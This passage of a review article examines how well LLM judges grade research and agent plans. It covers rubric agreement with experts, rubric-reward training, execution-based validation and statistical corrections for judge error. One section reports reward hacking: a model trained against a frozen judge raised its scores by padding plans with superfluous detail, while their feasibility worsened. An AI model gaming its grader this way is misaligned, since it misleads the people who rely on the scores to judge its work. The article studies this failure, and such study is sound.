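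The wording of the criteria mattered more than the number of grades. Adding short examples to the criteria raised two-grade agreement by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase them lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.56, close to guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge and the people were applying somewhat different criteria, and lengthening a rubric can make it less clear.

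### Checking one criterion at a time

More recent judges do much better on clear criteria. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues collected 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an output and a single criterion. Two-thirds of the pairs involve research reports, some from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, and the rest involve records of agents working on software. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair and agreed on 90.4% (a kappa of 0.81). The researchers rechecked the evidence where the groups disagreed.

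The table shows balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Records of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as people, even though the correct labels were based on people's own labels, which favours people in the comparison. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was within seven points of the best judge on reports but almost 18 points behind on coding records. The reports average about 7,000 tokens and the records about 49,000, and a judge may have to check every action in a record to answer one question. A research plan of a page or two is much shorter than either, so finding the relevant passage should rarely be the main difficulty.

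This test leaves out the harder part of grading a plan. Before labelling, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including one that required the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. They also removed criteria that depended on personal preference or combined several independent conditions. They had to do this to get reliable labels, but many important questions about a research plan depend on judgement, such as whether the reasons for an experiment are convincing or whether a simpler one would do. The results show that strong judges can apply a well-written criterion to a long text, but not that they can assess the qualities that are hardest to write down.

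### When the score becomes the reward

Goel and colleagues used rubric scores to train models to write better research plans. Carrying out each plan would have been too slow and expensive, and in medicine it could have harmed people. The training goals for machine learning came from 6,872 papers. For each goal, a language model wrote a reference solution based on the paper.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B and used a frozen copy of it as the judge. For each goal, the model wrote eight plans without seeing the rubric or the reference solution, and the judge used both to grade them. Training then made the model more likely to write plans like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write plans like the others. The researchers expected that the copy could grade plans it couldn't have written, because the rubric listed what to look for. References had helped judges of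 finance questions and tool-use plans in the same way.

The reward is

(items met ÷ items in the rubric) − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or isn't in the required format. The hypothetical plan for improving documentation would earn 0.6 at 700 words and −0.4 at 800. In early experiments without a limit, plans had become much longer, since each extra paragraph was another chance to satisfy an item. The researchers also told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, because models of this size were otherwise too lenient.

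At the end, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and the trained model for 100 new goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. The share who preferred the trained model's plan varied widely between criteria:

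| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77% |
| Would probably lead to better results | 73% |
| Tests its hypotheses soundly | 73% |
| Makes clear what to do | 44% |
| Is feasible, without needless complexity | 36% |

This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a rubric can capture part of what makes a research plan good. The experts gave their preferences before they saw the rubric, so it couldn't influence them. Training on rubrics that rewarded only superficial features should not have produced plans that experts preferred. But the experts only read the plans, and nobody carried them out, so the experts' predictions about results are untested.

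The experts also rated the rubric items. They considered 84% of the items at least necessary for a good plan and gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. In a typical rubric of ten, that leaves one or two items they considered unnecessary. They rated only the items in the rubrics, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether any were missing.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reference solutions, which a model had summarized from the original papers, met only 24% of the rubric items. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to important details that the summarizing model left out. A smaller model was trained with their method and its plans met 30%, but this doesn't mean that it plans better than the papers' authors did.

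### How far the judges agreed with the experts

Among the judges, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the three experts on 75% of the goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 74% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 50%. That majority probably favoured the trained model for about three-quarters of the goals, so a judge that always chose the trained model would have matched the experts about as often as GPT-5 and Gemini did. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.44 for GPT-5, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude.

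The experts may not have agreed with each other much either. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for 2. If each expert had an independent 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, we would expect about 34 and 3. The experts clearly favoured the trained model overall, but these totals are not evidence that they agreed on which goals were exceptions. A low kappa between a judge and the experts' majority preference could therefore reflect noise in the experts' preferences as well as the judge's mistakes.

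When the judges and experts disagreed on a single rubric item, it was almost always the judges who said that the plan failed it. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' failing verdicts but only 22% to 49% of their passing ones. Balanced accuracy calculated from these figures is between 60% and 70%, far below what Peng and colleagues found for newer judges on clearer criteria.

Much of this gap probably comes from different standards. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, while the judges had to reject it if the plan violated any of the seven guidelines. GPT-5 had tended to answer yes on Idea2Plan's simpler questions, so it isn't strict on every task. The judges agreed with each other much more on whether a plan satisfied the whole item (kappas of 0.57 to 0.63) than on whether it gave good reasons (0.20 to 0.35).

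The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of grader. The table shows the share of rubric items met in machine learning. The experts graded only 100 of the 685 test goals, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the rest.

| Grader | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 41% |
| Experts | 74% | 80% |

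Every grader found an improvement of five to seven percentage points, but they disagreed completely about whether the plans were mostly good or mostly bad. Rubric scores from one grader can be useful for comparing two models, but a claim that a model "meets 23% of requirements" means little unless it names the grader and states the grading rule.

### Higher scores without better plans

To check whether the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, Goel and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade plans from different stages of training. Claude had helped to select the training goals and rubric items, but the rewards came only from the training judge, the frozen copy of Qwen3-30B. The training judge's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude's scores stopped following them. The plans included more and more superfluous detail, which the training judge may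 have wrongly scored as specificity. The researchers used the version from step 100, so the experts never saw plans from later versions.

Even that version had become worse on cost and effort. As training went on, the training judge gave its plans higher grades for this, while Claude gave them lower ones. The experts sided with Claude, since only 36% preferred the trained model's plans for feasibility. The judge's seven guidelines include one that penalises needless complexity, so the failure was in how the training judge applied them.

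Checking with a stronger judge isn't always enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training against a judge can produce outputs that stronger judges also score highly, even though they aren't good answers. Developers of the strongest models also have no stronger judge to use, and Goel and colleagues say these developers would need human experts instead.

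Outside machine learning, the only evidence that training improved the plans comes from model judges, and it is mixed. The researchers trained separate models on medical papers and on recent preprints from eight scientific fields. The rubric scores Claude gave rose from 39% to 44% for the medical plans and from 24% to 28% for the others. But when Claude compared the plans directly, it preferred the trained model's in 29% of cases in both groups. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred them in 56% to 69% of cases.

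Claude's preferences matched the experts' poorly in machine learning, so they are weak evidence that the medical plans got worse. But Claude gave the trained models higher rubric scores while usually preferring the original model's plans, so at least one of these two grading methods must be a poor guide to quality. Experts in medicine and the other sciences could help settle which one by comparing the plans.

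## Judging a plan before it is carried out and measuring it afterwards

Asking more experts to compare research plans would show which plans experts prefer, but not which ones would work. The experts who preferred the plans from rubric training had only read them. To find out whether a verdict predicts how well a plan works, someone has to carry out the plans and compare the results with the verdicts. The few studies that do this suggest that experts often predict poorly, so a judge can agree with them and still be wrong.

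### Research ideas scored twice

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing its source. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote up the results in a short paper.

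Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the ideas as written proposals. For the new study, 58 reviewers scored the finished papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project had four or five reviews. The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | People's ideas, as proposals | People's ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
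| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On the review form for finished papers, an effectiveness score of 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, and 3 means roughly no improvement. Reviewers of the proposals expected the model's ideas to score 6, but the finished papers scored 4.13. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for people's on all four measures. People's ideas ended up scoring higher on all four, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could be due to chance.

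A judge that agreed perfectly with the proposal reviewers would have put the model's ideas more than a point ahead on effectiveness. It would have looked excellent when measured against those reviewers, but the experiments did not support its ranking.

The proposal scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for people's. The correlation for excitement about the model's ideas was −0.32. These correlations are uncertain because the groups are small. With 24 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. The fall in the model's average scores is stronger evidence that the proposal reviewers misjudged the ideas.

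### What the proposal reviewers missed

Many of the proposal reviewers assumed an idea would work when they scored it. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was "pretty hard to predict". Once there were results, almost all the reviewers took them into account. They also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that might not work elsewhere, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

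A more careful reader could have found some of the faults in advance. One of the model's ideas relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and another on two datasets that lack the information its experiments needed. A judge with a search tool might catch these problems, but even careful reading can't establish whether a new prompt will beat a simple one.

The researchers also had to scale down some ideas. The model often proposed studies with experts or native speakers, and in six projects the researcher replaced these with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One idea, about cultural role-play, had received high excitement scores largely because it included a study with native speakers. A reviewer later criticized the LLM judge that replaced that study. Leaving out these six projects doesn't change the overall study's conclusions.

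The later scores don't measure only the experiments' results either. The novelty score for the model's ideas fell by a full point, although an experiment can't make an idea less novel. Perhaps a finished paper makes it easier to see how much an idea resembles earlier work, or perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else. The effectiveness score, which depends most directly on the experiments, fell by 1.9 points for the model's ideas.

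### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used published results instead of reviewers' scores. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers that had tested both on at least three benchmarks. The model reads descriptions of both ideas, without results, and predicts which one won on more benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs.

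| Predictor | Test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with paper search, no training on pairs | 1,585 published pairs | 52% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 1,585 published pairs | 77% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 published pairs | 22 of 45 (49%) |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 published pairs | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 published pairs | 29 of 45 (64%) |
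| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 33 unpublished pairs | 21 of 33 (64%) |

The experts were researchers in natural language processing who judged pairs from their own areas and spent about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was no better than chance. The figure for the best experts is inflated because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same pairs.

The experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, about as often as reviewers agree on conference papers. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's own result counts towards the majority.

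The trained model's lead over the experts is less certain than its 77% accuracy on the full set. They were compared on only 45 pairs, and the model got seven more right than the experts' majority vote. With so few pairs, the model's true accuracy on pairs like these could be from 50% to 77%. Wen and colleagues also describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, so the experts might have done better on the full set.

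The scoring rule also makes it hard to tell how poorly the models without training performed. The researchers asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and counted a model as wrong if its answers conflicted. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25% rather than 50%. GPT-4.1's score of 52% could therefore understate its ability to judge ideas, and part of the gain from training could come from more consistent answers.

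Training on results alone worked best. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using its own explanations for pairs it had predicted correctly. Accuracy was then only 48%. They suspect that many of those explanations were unsound even though the answers were right.

### Keeping the results hidden

A model that has read a paper can recall its results instead of predicting them. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues required each test pair to include at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. They also limited the search tool to papers from before that date. People checked the extracted pairs over four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

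The descriptions could also give away the answer indirectly, for example if newer ideas usually win or if the winner gets a longer description. The system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and it was only slightly biased towards longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. The researchers then used a language model to propose other superficial cues, such as more complex mathematics, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% when the cue pointed to the better idea and 69% when it pointed to the worse one. Such cues may account for some of the system's success, but not all of it.

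The 33 unpublished pairs are the strictest test, because no model could have read the results online. They came from projects that researchers carried out for the work on model-written ideas, and each pair matched a new idea with an existing method. But the sample is too small to rule out guessing, since 21 correct out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 47%. A rule that always picked the existing method would have done as well if that method had won in about 21 of the pairs.

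### Forecasts in other studies

Later work supports the value of training on results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and found that small models trained on them matched or beat leading models without such training. The study covers only language processing and doesn't show how much the forecasts would help someone choose which ideas to pursue.

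Models can also predict scores without a second idea for comparison. *TasteVal* (2026) had them forecast the results of proposed machine-learning experiments. Some forecasting error is unavoidable because results vary randomly. The models have closed half the gap between that minimum and the error of a simple baseline, which assumes that each experiment will score the same as the last one. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The researchers left out experiments that the coding agent had failed to implement properly, so the models didn't have to account for faulty implementations.

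*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) suggests that language models find it easier to compare two training runs directly than to forecast each run's result separately. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of how two runs differed and predicted which would end with the better result. When they compared the runs directly, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 72% of the time and Claude Opus 5 was right 94% of the time. Ranking the same runs by each model's separate forecasts gave 54% and 62%. These figures exclude pairs with nearly equal results and come from only 69 pairs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39 for Claude Opus 5.

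In *SciPredict* (2026), models correctly predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences 14% to 26% of the time, and experts did so about 20% of the time. But the experts could tell which of their predictions were reliable. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most feasible to answer without running the experiment, and on 5% of those they considered least feasible. The models could not make this distinction. An expert who can identify the plans that nobody can assess is useful even with a low average score, while a judge that grades every plan with equal confidence gives no indication of which grades to trust.

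*Edustories* (2026) tested how well experts and models could predict the outcomes of real classroom cases. Experts were right 57% to 64% of the time and models 46% to 58%. The experts' most common mistake was predicting short-term success in cases that ended in failure, much as the proposal reviewers had been too optimistic about the model's research ideas.

### An agent's first plan and what happened next

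Plans for agents are easier to carry out, so researchers can test far more of them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) included 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that the agent explores through text. Gemma-4-26B judged each initial plan on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers gave it the goal, the available tools and the plan, and instructed it to ignore anything that happened during execution. The criteria included whether the plan covered the whole goal, used suitable tools and put its steps in a sensible order.

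The agents used their plans in five ways:

| How the agent used its plan | DeepSeek-V4: plan score | DeepSeek-V4: tasks completed | Qwen3.6: plan score | Qwen3.6: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read it, then acted freely | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |
| Followed it without changes | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Revised it along the way | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Split it into subgoals for separate workers | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
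| Tried several plans and kept the best run | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

The last method had the lowest plan scores and the highest success rates, but it also had several attempts at each task, so comparing tasks within one method is fairer. Within a method, tasks with better-scored plans hardly succeeded more often. The paper gives 20 correlations between plan score and success, covering both models, all five methods and two runs. The largest is 0.18, the average is 0.03, and 11 of the 20 are negative. With 134 tasks, chance alone would put about one correlation in 20 beyond 0.17 in either direction.

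One possible reason is that the judge gave nearly every plan a high score. If every plan in the group that averaged 2.84 scored 2 or 3, 84% of them scored 3, so the scores would do little to distinguish good plans from bad ones. Another is that agents often departed from their plans. When they could act freely, only about a quarter of their runs in ALFWorld kept to the plan's structure.

Neither reason fully explains the result. When the agent had to follow Qwen3.6's plans without changes, the plans averaged 2.44, which left more room for their scores to vary, but the correlations were still only 0.05 and 0.10.

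A reader of the plan also lacks facts that determine whether it works. For a task that involved heating a tomato, the agent wrote one plan to look for it in the fridge and another to look on the countertop. The two plans seem equally good when read, but the tomato was on the countertop. A stronger judge than Gemma-4-26B might find more faults in the plans, but it would still lack information about where the tomato was.

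### A judge that reads the finished run

Oota and colleagues also had a judge choose among finished runs. An agent without an explicit plan attempted each task three times, and the judge picked the best attempt from summaries of each. The judge wasn't told which attempts had succeeded.

| Tasks and agent | Average single attempt | Attempt the judge picked | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|---|
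| Household, DeepSeek-V4 | 44% | 53% | 60% |
| Household, Qwen3.6 | 54% | 66% | 76% |
| Websites (WebArena), DeepSeek-V4 | 46% | 45% | 59% |
| Websites (WebArena), Qwen3.6 | 33% | 39% | 55% |

On household tasks, the judge achieved more than half of the possible gain over picking an attempt at random. On websites, it achieved about a quarter of that gain for Qwen3.6 and none for DeepSeek-V4. Reading a record of the run can help a judge a great deal, but the judge may still fail to recognise success.

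### A critic with hidden information

Sun and colleagues, who had compared judges with human labels in their Agent Planning Benchmark, also tested whether a judge's criticism leads to better results. They used 200 tasks each from ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, two benchmarks for agents that use tools during a conversation. A model wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised it once. The researchers then compared agents using the original plan with agents using the revision. ToolSandbox measures how closely a run resembles the expected one, as a percentage, and τ²-bench gives an average reward between 0 and 1.

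| Benchmark and planner | Plans judged correct, before and after revision | Result of execution, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
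| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Results improved in all six comparisons, so the criticism probably helped. But Gemini 3 Pro had hidden reference information that the planner lacked. It was instructed not to reveal that information, yet even pointing out a missing step hints at the solution. The experiment supports using an informed critic, but it doesn't show whether a judge that has only the task and the plan could help as much.

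The share of plans judged correct rose far more than the results did. If Gemini 3 Pro also graded the revised plans, part of that rise may have come from revisions that addressed its criticisms without making the plans much more useful.

The τ²-bench figures also show that the verdict on a plan can differ from the outcome. Suppose each task earns a reward of 0 or 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 62% of tasks with its original plans, but only 43% of those plans were judged correct, so at least 19% of tasks succeeded with a plan judged incorrect. After revision, 83.5% of plans were judged correct but only 69% of tasks succeeded, so at least 14.5% of tasks failed with a plan judged correct. Some of these verdicts may have been wrong, but an agent can also recover from a bad plan or carry out a good one badly.

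### Why outcomes are imperfect evidence

The result of a single run depends partly on luck. Without an explicit plan, Qwen3.6 completed 54% of the household tasks in an average attempt, but it completed 76% of them at least once in three attempts. At least a third of the tasks must therefore have had both successes and failures, even though the agent and the task were the same each time.

Luck limits how well even a perfect judge can predict the result of a single run. Suppose half of a set of plans have a 70% chance of success, the other half have a 40% chance, and a judge knows which are which. Its scores would have a correlation of only 0.30 with the results of single runs. If each plan were run ten times, the correlation with the average results would be 0.71. A low correlation with single runs is therefore weak evidence against a judge, although the average of 0.03 in ALFWorld is low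 even by this standard.

Poor execution can also make a good plan look bad. DeepSeek-V4's plans had the same average score, 2.84, whether the agent acted freely or revised the plan along the way, but it completed 48% of tasks when acting freely and 64% when revising. Someone who saw only the outcomes would think the plans from the first method were worse. In research, results also depend on the experimenter, who may rescue a weak idea by choosing better datasets or waste a strong one through carelessness.

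The hardest gap to fill is how untried plans would have turned out. Suppose a judge accepts 40 of 100 plans, and 30 of those succeed. The 60 rejected plans were never carried out, so nobody knows how many would have worked. If 5 would have worked, the judge accepted 30 of the 35 good plans, or 86%. If 45 would have worked, it accepted only 30 of 75, or 40%.

Published research has the same gap, since ideas that fail often never appear in a paper. Wen and colleagues' pairs include losing ideas, but only ones that someone considered worth reporting, and they exclude ties. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random within each topic, but only 43 of the 66 people who started finished. One quit because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons. If a weak idea made some of the others more likely to quit, the finished projects would make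 the assigned ideas look better than they were.

Carrying out a random sample of the plans a judge rejects would show how many good ones it misses. With software agents, this may take only some computing time, and each plan can be run several times to reduce the effect of luck. At 103 hours of expert work per research idea, carrying out even ten rejected ideas would take about 1,000 hours.

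## How a judge's errors distort a planning score

Few benchmarks carry out or label every plan, so a planner's reported score is often the share of its plans that a judge accepted. That share can be far from the planner's true success rate. If researchers label a sample of the plans, they can measure the judge's error rates and correct the score. The correction is only useful if the judge can tell good plans from bad ones, and it can make the score less accurate if the judge's error rates differ between planners.

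### From the pass rate back to the success rate

Let θ be the share of plans that are valid, *a* the share of valid plans the judge accepts, and *f* the share of invalid plans it accepts. The judge's pass rate is then

*p* = θ × *a* + (1 − θ) × *f*.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*a* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

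When GPT-4 judged its own block-stacking plans in 2023, it accepted 54 of 55 valid plans and 38 of 45 invalid ones, so *a* was 0.982 and *f* was 0.844. It passed 92% of the plans overall, and the correction gives (0.92 − 0.844) ÷ (0.982 − 0.844), or 55%. This matches the true share of valid plans only because the error rates come from the same 100 plans. The correction is meant for new, unlabelled plans.

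If GPT-4 passed 93% of a new batch, the estimate would jump to 62%, because the formula divides every change in the pass rate by *a* − *f*, which is only 0.137 here. This difference, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts valid and invalid plans equally often. With GPT-4 as the judge, a planner that improved from 40% to 70% valid plans would raise its pass rate only from 90% to 94%.

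The table applies the formula to judges from earlier sections, assuming that 55% of the plans are valid.

| Judge | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | J | Pass rate | Change in estimate per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on its own block plans, 2023 | 98% | 84% | 0.14 | 92% | 7.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro on tool-use plans, no reference | 90% | 31% | 0.59 | 63% | 1.7 points |
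| Gemini 3 Pro on tool-use plans, with reference | 97% | 14% | 0.83 | 60% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5 on PlanBench plans | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.99 | 55% | 1.0 point |

An uncorrected score can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, almost the same rates as Gemini 3 Pro without a reference. This judge overstates a planner's success rate if the true rate is below 75% and understates it if the true rate is above 75%.

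### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score is uncertain because the judge grades a limited number of plans and because the error rates are estimated from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, their 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy.

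Someone with 100 labelled plans could also ignore the judge and report the share of those plans that are valid. Suppose 55 are valid, and a judge then grades 1,000 new plans, of which 55% are also valid. The table compares the resulting 95% intervals, using Lee and colleagues' formula for the two judges.

| Method | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 labels, no judge | 45% to 65% |
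| Correction with GPT-4's error rates from 2023 | 27% to 100% |
| Correction with Gemini 3 Pro's error rates, with reference | 47% to 63% |

Adding GPT-4's 1,000 verdicts in this way is much worse than ignoring them, and Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts help only a little. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. This holds even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

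### Error rates that change with the planner

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every planner would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this is safe if planners differ only in how often they succeed. But the share of valid plans that the judge accepts must also be the same for every planner, as must the share of invalid plans it accepts.

Results from the 2024 block-stacking test suggest that a judge's error rates on one set of plans often won't hold for another, because GPT-4 was more lenient with its own plans than with the researchers'. It passed 70 of its own 100 plans, but only 55 were valid. Correcting that pass rate with its acceptance rates for the researchers' plans (78% of valid ones and 11% of invalid ones) gives 88%, which is further from the true 55% than the uncorrected 70%.

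Planners can also fail in different ways. The same judge was much better at catching plans that missed the goal than plans with an impossible action. It would therefore accept a larger share of the invalid plans from a planner whose mistakes are mostly impossible actions than from one whose invalid plans mostly miss the goal.

This can reverse a ranking, as in the following hypothetical case:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
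|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| Valid plans accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Invalid plans accepted | 30% | 45% |
| Pass rate | 66% | 70% |
| Score corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 66% |

Planner B is worse, but its bad plans are more convincing. Correcting both scores with A's error rates doesn't help, because using the same error rates for both planners only divides the gap in their pass rates by J. As long as J is positive, the correction can make a wrong ranking look more decisive but cannot reverse it.

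*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared by both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

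Prediction-powered inference, a different method, got the direction right. It starts from the judge's pass rate and adjusts it by the average difference between the labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled sample. For example, if the judge passes 64% of all plans, and 65 of 100 labelled plans when only 56 are valid, the estimate is 64 − 9 = 55%. Fiedler used a version that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. That version put Gemma 15 points ahead, which was still too much.

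Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. Plans could be grouped by task length or type, though each group would need enough labels.

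High agreement doesn't rule out a reversed ranking either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − *r*. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when two models' true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − *r*). With 92% agreement, about what Gemini 3 Pro achieved on tool-use plans, that difference is 16 percentage points. This is a worst case, but the leading planners' scores often differ by less.

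They also prove that a judge can reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets 80 right, including those 70, and model B gets 90 right, including the same 70. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 90 and B scores only 80, because every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model. A planner that finds valid plans its judge can't follow could lose points in the same way.

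### How many labels a judge can save

Labelling a sample from every planner is the safest approach, but it removes much of the saving from using a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the saving that remains. They assume that each output is either right or wrong, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that people label a random sample. The judge can grade any number of further outputs. The method for combining labels and verdicts must be unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.

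Their first result is that no such method can make the labels go further than by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If ρ² is 0.5, for example, 100 labels can do the work of at most 200.

The second result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades succeeds. Together, the two results mean that such a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

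Suppose a planner writes 90 valid plans in 100 and a judge makes 10 mistakes in grading them. The most useful such judge would reject all 10 invalid plans, along with 10 valid ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct labels, ρ², would then be 0.44, and 100 labels combined with its verdicts would give as precise an estimate as 180 labels alone. If the judge instead made all its mistakes by accepting invalid plans, it would accept every plan and save no labels, even though it would still be right 90% of the time. When a planner rarely fails, a judge that errs as often as the planner provides little information about the planner's failure rate.

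The first result can be applied to the judges in earlier sections. The tool-use figures combine plans from 12 models, so they are only a rough guide to any one planner.

| Judge and plans | ρ² | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on its own block plans, 55% valid | 0.06 | 107 |
| Gemini 3 Pro on tool-use plans, no reference, 57% correct | 0.37 | 158 |
| Gemini 3 Pro on tool-use plans, with reference, 57% correct | 0.71 | 344 |
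| The same judge with the same error rates, if 95% were correct | 0.50 | 199 |

The limit of one half does not apply to GPT-4 here, because it judged 61% of the plans correctly and only 55% were valid. But its verdicts were so weakly related to validity that they could save hardly any labels. Gemini 3 Pro could save more than half when it had the reference. The reference makes judging easier, so this result fits the exception Dorner and colleagues make for tasks where judging is much easier than doing. The last row shows that even Gemini 3 Pro with the reference would become less useful as planners improved.

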